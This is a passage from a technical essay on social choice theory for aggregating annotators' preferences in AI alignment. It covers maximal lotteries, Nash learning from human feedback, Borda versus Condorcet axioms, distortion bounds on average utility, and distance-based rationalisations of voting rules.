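This is a real way out, and it is relevant to reward models, which score every response and so produce a ranking. But it is still troubling that A drops to second when the groups merge, after tying for first in one and coming first in the other. The more detailed the output, the less often two groups agree on it, and the less reinforcement requires. A developer who mainly cares which response comes first may reasonably feel that the weakened condition no longer covers the case that made it attractive.

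### Maximal lotteries

Another way out is to let the rule return probabilities. Write M(y, z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. If one response is drawn from a lottery p and another from a lottery q, the expected majority margin of p over q is

Σ p(y) q(z) M(y, z),

summed over all pairs of responses. A maximal lottery is a p for which this is zero or more against every q, so no other lottery beats it on average. One always exists, by John von Neumann's theorem about two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a lottery is the best strategy in a game where each player names a response and the winner collects the majority margin.

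If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. For the nineteen annotators, it therefore gives B every time, despite the 10 to 9 votes. In a cycle, it randomises. Suppose A beats B by a margin a, B beats C by b and C beats A by c, and the lottery gives the three responses probabilities p, q and r. The lottery breaks even against each response only if

cr = aq, ap = br and bq = cp.

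The solution is p = b/(a + b + c), q = c/(a + b + c) and r = a/(a + b + c). Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the cycle with three annotators, all the margins are equal, so each response gets probability one third.

In Young's example, sixty voters compare three crime policies. More police beats longer sentences by 6 votes, longer sentences beats training by 24, and training beats more police by 10. The maximal lottery chooses more police with probability 60 per cent, longer sentences with 25 per cent and training with 15 per cent, whereas Kemeny's rule ranks more police last. The lottery gives more police the highest probability because training, the only policy that beats it, loses heavily to longer sentences.

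Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, characterise maximal lotteries with two main conditions. Population-consistency, a form of reinforcement, requires that any lottery two groups both choose is also among those the merged group chooses. Composition-consistency applies to near-copies, which are responses that every annotator ranks next to one another. Adding near-copies must not change the probability of any other response, and the copies must divide their combined probability as they would if they were the only responses. They prove that no rule without randomisation meets both conditions, given mild background assumptions that include some decisiveness, and that maximal lotteries are the only rule that does when randomisation is allowed.

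Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, carry the theorem over to ordinary profiles with a finite number of voters. Their background conditions are:

- Homogeneity: copying the whole group leaves the result unchanged.
- Faithfulness: with one voter and two alternatives, the rule does not choose only the one the voter likes less.
- Continuity: if a lottery is the only choice however many copies of one group join a second, fixed group, then it is among the choices of the copied group alone.
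- Resolvability: whenever several lotteries are tied, adding some single voter leaves only one.

The set of lotteries a rule returns must also include every mixture of its members. Most of these conditions are necessary, although Brandl and Brandt leave open whether homogeneity is. The theorem also assumes an endless supply of possible alternatives, which is odd for an election but natural for a language model.

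Dropping either main condition allows other rules. Random dictatorship, which picks an annotator at random and returns their favourite, is population-consistent. On the nineteen rankings it gives A 37 per cent and B and C about 32 per cent each. It fails composition-consistency because it divides probability between near-copies using only the rankings of annotators who put one of them first. Computing the lottery from the cubes of the margins keeps composition-consistency but breaks population-consistency. For Young's sixty voters, using the cubes would raise the probability of choosing more police from 60 to 92 per cent, so population-consistency determines how much a large margin should count.

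Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict in the nine-annotator example much as Kemeny does. The first group chooses a lottery with equal chances for all three options, and the second chooses A with certainty, so the two groups have no lottery in common.

Randomising would be hard to accept in a presidential election. Brandl and colleagues think it suits decisions that recur often and matter little each time, such as where a group of coworkers has lunch. A language model answers similar prompts many times and usually samples its answers anyway, so the objection to randomising seems weaker for language models, at least on matters of style. The objection is stronger for medical advice, where good answers to other people don't make up for an occasional bad one.

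Developers can aim for a maximal lottery without fitting a reward. Halpern and colleagues explain that Nash learning from human feedback looks for the model whose responses do best, in pairwise preference, against its strongest rival model. For one prompt, with a finite set of responses and no penalty for drift, the solution is a maximal lottery. They also warn that its protection against copies covers only exact duplicates. A response that differs even slightly from another can still change the lottery.

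### Maskin's case for Borda

Arrow's independence condition excludes Borda, because Borda's collective order of B and C can change when an annotator moves only A. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that the condition is too strong, because the main reason to want independence is to prevent spoilers and a weaker condition does that. Under Maskin's modified independence, the collective order of two responses may depend only on each annotator's order of the two and on how many other responses the annotator places between them.

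His example of a spoiler is a plurality election with three candidates. Forty per cent of voters rank them Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25 per cent rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 per cent rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him. If the 25 per cent move Rubio from first place to last, Kasich wins. The winner changes even though no voter reorders Kasich and Trump or ranks Rubio between them in either case, so plurality violates the modified condition.

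Borda satisfies the modified condition because the gap between the points an annotator gives to two responses depends only on how many others the annotator ranks between them. When two of the nineteen annotators changed BCA to BAC, they moved A between B and C, so the modified condition allows the collective order of B and C to change.

Maskin argues that the number of responses ranked between two others matters because it is evidence of how strongly someone prefers one to the other. Suppose an observer knows nothing that distinguishes the responses in advance, so any assignment of three utility levels r > t > s to them is equally likely. If an annotator ranks A between B and C, the utility gap between B and C is r − s. The gap is smaller if A is below both (r − t) or above both (t − s). Maskin adds that the observer can infer nothing else about preference strength without further assumptions,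 so the modified condition relaxes Arrow's by exactly as much as this evidence requires.

His theorem shows that, with a continuum of voters, Borda is the only rule for collective rankings that accepts every profile and satisfies modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, continuity and ranking consistency. Ranking consistency is much weaker than Young's reinforcement. It requires only that if several groups all return the same ranking without ties, the top response in that ranking is also top for the merged group. Copeland and Kemeny satisfy it too, so among familiar rules it is mainly modified independence that singles out Borda. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finitely many voters by replacing continuity with a condition that small changes in preferences not have an excessive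 effect.

A special case shows how the conditions produce Borda's arithmetic. Suppose annotators give only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB.

1. If a third of the annotators give each ranking, A and B must tie. If A came above B, rotating the three labels would also put B above C and C above A, which is impossible in a ranking.
2. ABC and CAB both place A directly above B. By modified independence, moving annotators from one of these rankings to the other cannot affect the order of A and B. They therefore tie whenever exactly a third of the annotators rank BCA.
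3. By positive responsiveness, A is above B if more than two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, and below B if fewer do.

Each annotator with the ranking BCA places B two steps above A, which exactly balances two annotators who place A one step above B. If 60 per cent place A one step above B and the other 40 per cent rank the responses BCA, B therefore comes out ahead. None of the conditions mentions comparing the strength of different people's preferences, but together they fix this two-to-one ratio.

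That result is impressive but calls for caution. The evidence about strength concerns one person's ranking, and it supports only the claim that a gap of two places tends to mean a stronger preference than a gap of one, not that the preference is twice as strong. Near-copies cause another problem. If a close paraphrase of B always ranks directly below B, it falls between B and C for annotators who prefer B to C, but not for those who prefer C to B. Borda therefore treats the first group's preferences as stronger, although a developer who can read the responses knows that the paraphrase is no evidence of this.

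### Saari and Risse on Borda and Condorcet

The mathematician Donald Saari has defended Borda by breaking profiles into parts. He argues that some groups of annotators balance one another completely, so their votes should amount to a tie. Two people with opposite rankings are one such group, and three people whose rankings form a Condorcet cycle are another. A good rule should give the same result whether or not these groups are present.

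The nineteen rankings divide up as follows:

| Ranking | All annotators | In two cycles | In opposite pairs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ACB | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| BCA | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| CAB | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CBA | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Three annotators remain, and two of them put C first and B second. Setting aside the cycles alone changes the majority between B and C. Among the thirteen annotators outside the two cycles, C beats B by 7 to 6 and A by 8 to 5. The six inside the cycles prefer B to C by 4 to 2, so B beats C by 10 to 9 overall. The formula used to explain Young's theorem splits this one-vote margin into −2/3 from the Borda counts and 5/3 from the cyclic part. Saari would say that B wins only because of votes that should have cancelled out.

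He also argues that majority voting discards the fact that each annotator is consistent. Three annotators who rank ABC, BCA and CAB produce the same pairwise totals as two people who irrationally prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, plus one with the reverse cycle. A rule that handles each pair separately can't distinguish the two groups. The Borda count can't either, because it can also be computed from pairwise totals. It does treat both cases as ties, which may be an advantage over majority voting.

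The philosopher Mathias Risse replied in *Why the Count de Borda Cannot Beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005) that both Saari's objections to majority rule and his positive case for Borda fail. Risse thinks neither Borda's supporters nor Condorcet's have arguments that ought to convince the other side.

The example of the nineteen annotators suggests why. A supporter of Condorcet can agree that the six annotators in the cycles would produce a tie on their own, yet hold that their votes still matter once the other thirteen are included. Four of the six prefer B to C, and the choice is now between B and C. Removing the six assumes that a tie within part of the group has no bearing on the whole, which is the reinforcement axiom that Condorcet's supporters have already given up. Likewise, a supporter of Borda need not be persuaded by the fact that ten annotators prefer B to C, since the dispute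 is about whether a majority on one pair is decisive.

### Whether the axioms are chosen to suit the rule

Borda's supporters start from cancellation and reinforcement, and Condorcet's start from a condition about majorities. Historically, each side has often picked its rule first and then looked for axioms that yield it, as a sceptic might suspect. Young was looking for conditions that describe Borda, and nobody would have arrived at composition-consistency without some interest in near-copies.

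That history doesn't make the axioms false, because people can judge each one in simple cases without knowing which rule it leads to. Most would accept that a single annotator's favourite should win if nobody else votes, and that two batches which both favour C should favour C when combined. Cancellation is more open to doubt. When two annotators rank ABC and CBA, it requires a three-way tie, but one could argue that B is the natural compromise because nobody puts it last. Anyone who holds that view has a specific reason to reject Young's argument for Borda.

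However, reinforcement and the Condorcet condition contradict each other, even though both look right in simple cases. At least one of them must fail in some harder case. Someone who accepted it may reasonably change their mind after seeing the nine-annotator example, so agreement to an axiom is provisional until one has seen what follows from it.

People may also want different axioms for different decisions. Dai and Fleisig mention political theorist David Miller's 1992 argument that Borda often works well but that key normative decisions might require majority rule. For a language model, this could mean using Borda to choose the best way to explain a mathematical problem and majority rule to decide whether to refuse certain requests. The axioms would still be useful, but somebody would have to decide which axioms apply to which prompts.

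### Which axioms carry over to reward modelling

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig therefore argue that an axiom for reward models must apply to scores instead of a single winner, and must distinguish the responses and annotators in the training data from those outside it.

Some axioms lose their purpose under these conditions. Resolvability, in the sense of avoiding ties, matters when one candidate must take office, but two responses with equal scores do no harm. The majority criterion, which requires a response that most voters rank first to win, has no clear equivalent here. Dai and Fleisig also think that strategy-proofness, the requirement that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, is less pressing when there are very many responses and the output is a set of scores. They cite work on binary classification in which substantially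 changing the result required about 10 per cent of evaluators to coordinate. One could add that paid contractors usually have little stake in how the model behaves, but that reason doesn't apply if the feedback comes from the model's users or an organised campaign.

Independence of near-copies is a minor concern in most elections but a central one when a language model writes the candidates. Unanimity (Pareto optimality) applies to reward models as well. Halpern and colleagues defend it as a minimum standard because a rule that violates it ignores the strongest consensus annotators can express, yet a trained reward model can still violate it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* proposes using axioms both to specify how a model should be built and to audit it afterwards. A developer could then test whether a reward model satisfies the reinforcement axiom, for example by training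 on two batches separately and then together, without first accepting any theorem about which rule is best.

Dai and Fleisig translate three axioms in detail. They describe each response as a list of features a, and each annotator i by a list of weights θᵢ, so that the annotator's reward for the response is θᵢ · a. The reward model is a function f. Unanimity then requires that if every annotator's reward for a exceeds their reward for a′ by more than ε, f(a) exceeds f(a′) by more than ε. Their version of consistency asks the same when every sufficiently large group of annotators, modelled separately, would give a the higher score by that amount. Their version of Condorcet consistency is

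if E[θᵢ · (a − a′)] > ε, then f(a) − f(a′) > ε,

where E is the average over the population.

The average depends on how strongly annotators prefer each option, so it can conflict with the majority preference it is meant to capture. Suppose ten annotators prefer B to C by 0.1 and nine prefer C to B by 1. A majority prefers B, so Condorcet's original condition favours B. The average favours C by about 0.42, so for a small ε the translated condition requires C to have the higher score.

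The translation also removes the conflict with reinforcement. The average reward, f(a) = E[θᵢ · a], satisfies all three translated axioms, which no rule could do in Young and Levenglick's setting. Unlike the originals, the new axioms refer to how strongly people prefer each response, which ordinary comparisons don't record. A developer who adopts them has therefore accepted average benefit as the goal, but still has to find a rule that approximates it using only the order of people's preferences.

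## The view that the rule should lose the least welfare

Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators prefer response y to response z by 0.1 on some scale of benefit, and the other 40 per cent prefer z by 1. Response y wins the vote, but on average it leaves people 0.34 worse off than z would, since 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34. On the welfare view, y should not have won, because a response matters for how much good it does people. Rankings are incomplete evidence of that good because they omit the strength of each preference.

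A developer who knew everyone's utilities, meaning how good each response is for each person, could pick the response with the highest average utility and would need no voting rule. But the developer sees only comparisons, which are compatible with many sets of utilities. The welfare view therefore recommends the rule with the smallest worst-case loss in average utility across those sets. This gives people who disliked the chosen response a reason to accept it, which the nearest-consensus view had trouble providing. The reason is that the response does more good overall, or comes as close to that as the data allow.

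### Why vote shares don't reveal average utility

Annotators who always choose the response they like more would cast the same votes if the 60 per cent preferred y by 1 and the 40 per cent preferred z by 0.1. Then y would be better by 0.56 on average.

Real annotators sometimes pick the response they like less, especially when their preference is weak. Weak preferences therefore partly cancel out, so the votes partly reflect how strong preferences are. Suppose each person has their own utilities u, between 0 and 1, and picks y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where η measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If η is 4.6, a person with the largest possible gap of 1 picks the response they prefer 99 per cent of the time, and a person with a gap of 0.1 does so only 61 per cent of the time. In the opening example, y then gets 37 per cent of the votes instead of 60, and z wins.

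If the probability of picking y rose linearly with the utility gap, y's vote share would be one half plus a constant times the average gap. Vote shares would then measure average utility exactly, and with enough annotators Borda, Copeland and Kemeny would all give the same order. But the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. At η = 4.6, a gap of 1 moves the probability 49 points away from one half and a gap of 0.1 moves it 11 points, so a preference ten times as strong counts for less than five times as much. Halpern and colleagues explain that whenever the probability is not linear in the gap, two populations can produce identical vote shares but differ in average utility, even with only two responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise concludes that developers cannot learn the average reward from anonymous preferences.

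### The loss that no rule can avoid

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a rule can lose for this reason. Let U(x) be the average utility of response x, and let U(f) be the average utility of what rule f selects after seeing unlimited comparisons. The distortion of f is

dist(f) = sup [max U(x) / U(f)],

where the maximum is over responses and the supremum is over all populations whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and whose choices follow the formula above. A distortion of 2 means that the rule may deliver only half of the average utility that was available.

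Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose that 18.7 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from any other, while the remaining 81.3 per cent get 0 from a and 0.1 from each of the others. At η = 4.6, the minority's stronger preference for a offsets the majority's weaker preference against it, so the votes split evenly on every pair of responses. But the average utility is 0.187 for a and 0.081 for each other response. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the data don't show which response is a, so no rule can do better than choosing at random. When there are many responses, a random choice will nearly always select one with less than half the average utility of a.

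Making the majority larger and its preference weaker raises the ratio towards

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.34 at η = 4.6. Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per annotator. For large η, this limit is roughly η/2. It gets worse as people choose more reliably, because a person who nearly always picks their preferred response reveals little about how much they prefer it.

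### Nash learning from human feedback

The training method proposed in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) attains this limit. It trains a language model directly on pairwise preferences, without fitting a reward. Training is treated as a game between two policies, where a policy is a model's distribution over responses. Each policy draws a response to the same prompt, and the score of π against π′ is the chance that a random annotator prefers π's response. The goal is to find the policy with the highest score against its strongest opponent. Since both players have the same options, that policy wins at least half the time against every opponent.

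In practice, the game also penalises each player for drifting from the original model. The 2023 paper's main algorithm trains the model against a mixture of its current and original versions, and its experiments applied the approach to summarising text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that simple self-play may be unstable, proposes a stabilised version, and uses it to train large language models.

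For a single prompt with no penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, so the method selects B on the nineteen rankings, whereas Borda selects C. C's wide margin over A has no effect because a good opponent facing C would play B, not A.

The guarantee about average utility follows from one inequality. Let L = ¼ be the slope of σ at zero, where it is steepest, and let ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η be its average slope between 0 and η. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

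σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η(Lu − ℓv).

When u is at least v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the left side is at most ηL(u − v). When u is less than v, the left side is at most ηℓ(u − v). Both bounds are at most the right side because L is at least ℓ.

Now let u be a person's utility for a response drawn from the Nash policy π, and v their utility for one drawn from the best available policy π*. Averaged over people and responses, the left side is π's win rate against π* minus one half, which cannot be negative. So

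0 ≤ L U(π) − ℓ U(π*), and therefore U(π*) / U(π) ≤ L/ℓ.

The ratio L/ℓ is exactly the limit that no rule can beat. The proof works because the best policy, π*, is one of the possible opponents, though nobody knows which one. It still works when policies may drift only so far from the original model, as long as π* has to obey the same limit.

### What the usual reward model guarantees

Without a limit on drift, standard reward modelling selects the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues bound its distortion at (L/ℓ)², or about 5.5 at η = 4.6, by applying the inequality twice, once to the Borda winner and once to the best response, each against a random opponent. They also show that Borda's distortion is always higher than the Nash method's and, for large η, is at least about η, twice the Nash figure. The true value lies between these bounds, so Borda has a weaker guarantee in the unconstrained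 case, but this result doesn't establish how much weaker.

A limit on drift can make the default far worse. In an example with three responses, a, b and c, and η again equal to 4.6, 96 per cent of people value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0. The other 4 per cent value b at 1 and the rest at 0. The average value of a is therefore 0.21, and that of b is only 0.04. But b wins 4.9 per cent of its comparisons with c, while a wins 4.6 per cent. If 99 per cent of the responses drawn for comparison are c, these comparisons largely determine the fitted rewards, and b gets a higher reward than a.

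This does no harm if training can move the model to c. But if the original model hardly ever writes c and the drift limit keeps it that way, the model has to choose mainly between a and b. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to b, which is about five times worse than a. In a version of the example with η = 10, b is about 500 times worse. Nash learning would choose a, because a beats b in 70 per cent of direct comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η under a drift limit, and that it has no upper bound if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently. They raise the same worry about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes and compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

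The exponential result requires comparisons full of responses that the model itself almost never gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues examine this mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* and defend RLHF as a "decent" way to serve average utility. As Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) describe the result in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, distortion grows at most in proportion to η if developers draw both responses from the original model and cut off extreme rewards before the final stage of training. This is the same rate as Nash learning, though possibly with a larger constant. The case against the default is therefore strongest when developers reuse comparisons of other models' responses, and much weaker when they collect comparisons of their own model's responses.

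### What richer questions buy

The lower bound assumes one comparison per annotator. A second comparison from the same person can reveal more, because someone who loves a will tend to choose it both times. But Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to every rule that gives a Condorcet loser at most an equal share of the probability. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses every majority contest. In their construction, a narrowly loses every contest even though it has the highest average utility. A developer who collects more data to improve average utility must therefore sometimes be willing to choose a response that a majority rejects in every comparison, which many people would find hard to accept.

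Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, reach a more optimistic result under stronger assumptions. Like Dai and Fleisig, they take an annotator's utility for a response to be a weighted sum of the response's features, with the annotator's own weights θ. One comparison per annotator is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Let q be the first response's features minus the second's, and suppose each answer is recorded as q if the annotator prefers the first response and −q if they prefer the second. Averaged over values of q in all directions, an annotator's records equal a fixed multiple of θ. Averaged over the whole population as well, they equal the same multiple of the mean θ, and average utility depends only on that mean.

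This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because Ge and colleagues assume that developers can ask about every direction and that every annotator's weights have the same length. The second assumption means that no annotator cares more overall than any other, which is information about strength of preference that the comparisons don't contain.

Even in this model, one comparison per annotator does not show how unequally a response benefits people, because votes can split evenly whether annotators have strong opposing preferences or are indifferent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a similar ambiguity, in which a split among forced choices may come from lasting differences between people or from people who had no clear preference. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per annotator reveal the entire distribution of weights. A single question is also enough if it lets annotators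 say whether their preference is strong.

Another option is to ask annotators to choose the best of three responses, which records the favourites that pooled pairwise comparisons lose. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that best-of-three choices can show how annotators' rewards for different responses are correlated, which pairwise choices cannot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports a similar argument by Chidambaram and co-authors that pairwise labels can be insufficient for direct preference optimisation when there are hidden groups with different preferences.

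Developers could also record how long annotators take to choose. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of decision-making, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to recover the population's average preference from anonymous choices and response times, without knowing the threshold in advance. Standard datasets don't yet record response times. For long answers, they would probably be a noisy measure of preference strength, since annotators spend much of the time reading.

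Developers could get some of this information with almost no extra work, because they often collect full rankings or graded answers already. They would only need to keep each annotator's answers together and stop reducing graded answers to wins and losses.

### Whether the utilities mean anything

Averaging utilities assumes that a gap of 0.5 means the same for one person as for another, and many economists have doubted that such comparisons make sense. Gölz and colleagues' model defines the comparison by using the same η for everyone, so two people have equal gaps if they choose equally reliably. But reliability also depends on attention. If a careful annotator picks their preferred response 95 per cent of the time and a hurried one does so 75 per cent of the time, the model treats the first person's preference as about 2.7 times as strong, even if both people feel equally strongly.

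A supporter can reply that training one model for everybody involves trading off people's interests anyway, and that rough comparisons of their welfare are often easy. In the example of the college applicants, few would deny that missing a grant is worse than reading an unnecessary paragraph. This reply seems convincing when the stakes are very unequal, but less so for tone or length, where nobody has a good idea how one person's irritation compares with another's.

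Putting everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 also limits how much any one person can count. This resembles giving each person one vote, but it understates the stakes for someone whose health depends on the answer. The zero point matters too, because distortion is a ratio. In the example with the drift limit, a was worth 0.21 and b was worth 0.04, so a was worth about five times as much. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for every response would change nobody's choices, but the averages would become 1.21 and 1.04, and the ratio would fall to 1.16. A distortion guarantee of 2.34 therefore means little unless zero utility is defined.

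The worst-case standard raises another difficulty, which is easiest to see if annotators make no errors. Suppose each of the nineteen gets 1 from their favourite response, 0 from the one they rank last, and an unknown amount in between from the middle one.

| Response chosen | Its lowest possible total | Highest possible total for a rival | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 15 (C) | 2.14 |
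| B | 6 | 15 (C) | 2.50 |
| C | 6 | 14 (B) | 2.33 |

The worst-case standard now selects A, which ten of the nineteen annotators rank last. Older research on distortion has the same problem. Gölz and colleagues note that plurality was the best deterministic rule by that standard, while Borda and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner had infinite distortion. They consider such recommendations unnatural and propose their model of noisy choices as a remedy.

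With this remedy, the recommended response depends on how people make mistakes. If choices follow the logistic formula, the rule with the best guarantee picks B, whereas taking the rankings at face value favours A. If the developer assumes that a middle response is worth one half on average, the expected totals are 8 for A, 10 for B and 10.5 for C, so C is chosen. All three calculations are meant to maximise average utility.

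Worst-case reasoning has the advantage that it doesn't require guessing how much a middle response is worth. However, its guarantee is limited by the least favourable population, which may be very unusual. Brodkey and colleagues tested Nash learning on ratings that 3,369 people had given to four coffees. They simulated the comparisons, so they could measure welfare directly from the ratings. At η = 4, the loss ratio for the worst-off of six overlapping groups averaged 1.27, well below the 2.07 that the theory permits for the population as a whole. The experiment didn't include a Bradley-Terry reward model, so it provides no evidence that Nash learning does better than the default.

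### Average utility and the people who lose

A rule can maximise average utility by making a few people much worse off. If a response makes 95 per cent of people better off by 0.1 and 5 per cent worse off by 1, the average still rises. Gölz and colleagues themselves describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population.

In the coffee study, Nash learning raised the population's average welfare compared with serving the four coffees at random, but it lowered welfare for several groups. When the simulated annotators always chose the coffee they had rated higher, the worst group's ratio was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 under random serving. Brodkey and colleagues propose giving different groups different mixtures of responses, which reduced the ratio to 1.08. They prove that this method gives every group the guarantee that Nash learning gives the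 whole population, and that a group whose members share a favourite loses almost no welfare.

This method requires knowing which groups people belong to, and somebody has to choose the groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* adds that one policy for everyone may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes.

If everyone has to get the same model, a developer can aim to distribute welfare more equally. Nash welfare, which is unrelated to Nash learning, multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so Nash welfare favours the first. Ge and colleagues also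 consider subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average utility, where the multiple reflects how much the developer dislikes inequality.

Nash welfare avoids part of the comparability problem. Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every response, so the order stays the same and nobody has to decide whether one person's scale matches another's. But it needs a meaningful zero for each person, and a response that gives even one person nothing has a product of zero however much it helps everyone else. Both aims also depend on how benefits are spread across people, so a developer who adopts either needs more than a single ungraded comparison from each annotator.

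## Whether any argument singles out one rule

A developer who already favours one of the three responses can defend it with any of the four approaches. For the nineteen annotators, these premises would do:

| Approach | A wins if | B wins if | C wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest consensus | consensus is a shared favourite and distance counts replaced ballots | consensus is a shared ranking and distance counts swaps | consensus is a shared favourite and distance counts swaps |
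| Correct answer | annotators put the best response first half the time and in each lower place a quarter of the time | annotators misjudge every pair equally often and the aim is the likeliest ranking | the best response is half as likely to be in each lower place as in the one above it |
| Axioms | only first choices may count | a Condorcet winner must win | annotators who split evenly on every pair produce a tie |
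| Welfare | the rule must limit the worst case and annotators make no errors | the rule must limit the worst case and errors follow the logistic formula | a middle response is worth half as much as a favourite |

(The axioms for A and C also need reinforcement and a few milder conditions.)

Each rule follows validly from its premises, but someone has to choose those premises, whether they are a consensus class and a distance, a noise model, a set of axioms or a measure of welfare. If someone chooses them to reach a rule they already prefer, the derivation only restates that preference.

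Every argument has premises, so being free to choose them is not a defect in itself. An argument becomes circular when the only reason to accept a premise is the rule that follows from it. The distance in the universal theorem is the extreme case, because its definition mentions the rule. People could accept most of the premises in the table for other reasons. One way to check whether a premise has independent support is to ask supporters of rival rules about it before anyone has worked out which rule it implies. For example, they could be asked whether moving a favourite to the bottom of a ranking is a bigger change than swapping the top two.

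### Plausible premises exclude too little

A justification needs premises that people have reason to accept independently of the rule they support. The estimation view meets this standard best, because a developer can test a noise model, though only on prompts that have a correct answer. The welfare view relies on comparisons of welfare between people, which nobody can measure. People can judge axioms in simple cases, but they may accept two that conflict. The consensus view meets the standard least well, since little besides intuition supports choosing one measure of distance between rankings over another.

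An argument for one rule must also exclude its rivals, but the premises that nearly everybody accepts exclude few. Plurality, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all treat annotators alike, treat responses alike and never choose a response if everyone prefers another particular response to it. Under many noise models, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny also find the correct ranking with enough annotators. Each approach needs a more specific premise to single out one rule, such as cancellation or a particular way of counting errors, and supporters of rival rules usually dispute that premise.

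Finally, the argument has to fit the data developers have. The welfare results and the maximum likelihood reading of the Bradley-Terry loss come closest because they start from separate comparisons, while swap distances and most characterisation theorems need complete rankings. The estimation view probably comes nearest to meeting all three requirements, but only for prompts where annotators are trying to find a correct answer.

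### Looking for a rule with two justifications

It would be harder to accuse a rule's supporters of tailoring a premise if the same premise supported the rule in two different ways. In 2010, Elkind and colleagues looked for rules of this kind. They noticed that the consensus view and the estimation view can involve the same calculation. If distances are additive, the nearest shared ranking is the r that minimises

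Σ d(vᵢ, r),

where vᵢ is annotator i's ranking. The most likely correct ranking is the r that minimises Σ −log P(vᵢ | r). The two sums agree if P(v | r) is proportional to e^(−d(v, r)). A rule passes the test if a single function d serves both purposes. This function must be a true distance, so it must be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, which noise models don't otherwise require.

With three responses, four numbers describe any distance that treats the responses alike:

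- t, for swapping the top two (ABC to BAC);
- b, for swapping the bottom two (ABC to ACB);
- c, for a rotation (ABC to BCA or CAB);
- f, for a full reversal (ABC to CBA).

Kemeny passes with t = b = 1, c = 2 and f = 3, which are the numbers of swaps.

Plurality comes close to being justified by a distance. Under the odd distance described earlier, with b = c = 1 and t = f = 2, the top response of the nearest shared ranking is the plurality winner. But no distance always gives the whole plurality order. Suppose two annotators rank the responses ACB and one ranks them BCA. Counting first places gives the order ABC, whose total distance from the three annotators' rankings is 2b + c. The total for ACB is f. By the triangle inequality, f is at most b + c, because one can go from ACB to BCA through ABC, so ACB is always nearer.

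Borda fails even if the distance only has to find the winner. Suppose k annotators rank ACB and k rank BCA. All three options then tie under Borda, so one more annotator decides the winner, which is C if that person ranks CAB and A if they rank ACB. The first 2k annotators are at a total distance of k(t + c) from CAB and kf from ACB. The extra annotator shifts the difference between these totals by only t in either direction. For the extra vote to be decisive however large k is, t + c must equal f. Since f is at most b + c, t is at most b.

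Now suppose four annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA, CAB and ACB. A has 5 Borda points, C has 4 and B has 3, so A should win alone. The distances are 2c + b to ABC, b + f + t to ACB and 2c + t to CAB. ABC cannot be nearer than CAB, because b is at least t. ACB could be nearer only if b + t were less than c, but two swaps produce a rotation, so c is at most b + t. Therefore no additive distance to a shared ranking gives Borda. (The four-annotator profile replaces the last step of the published proof, which doesn't follow as printed. Kemeny's distances meet every condition that the proof has established by that point.)

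STV fails as well. In the earlier profile, nine annotators rank ABC, nine rank BCA and one ranks CAB, and STV elects A. ABC and BCA are equally far from this profile, so A can win only if ACB is nearer than BAC, which requires f to be less than t. If the last annotator switches to CBA, STV elects B. But with f less than t, ABC is now nearer than BCA, and ACB is still nearer than BAC, so the nearest consensus has A on top. Elkind and colleagues conclude that Kemeny is the best of the four rules by this test, followed by plurality, Borda and STV.

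### How the test depends on its own premises

The test defines consensus as agreement on a whole ranking, so that a single ranking can stand for both the consensus and the truth. But Elkind and colleagues point out that Kemeny's swap distance also leads to Borda if the consensus is a shared top choice. One can run a matching test for that case, in which the unknown truth is only which response is best.

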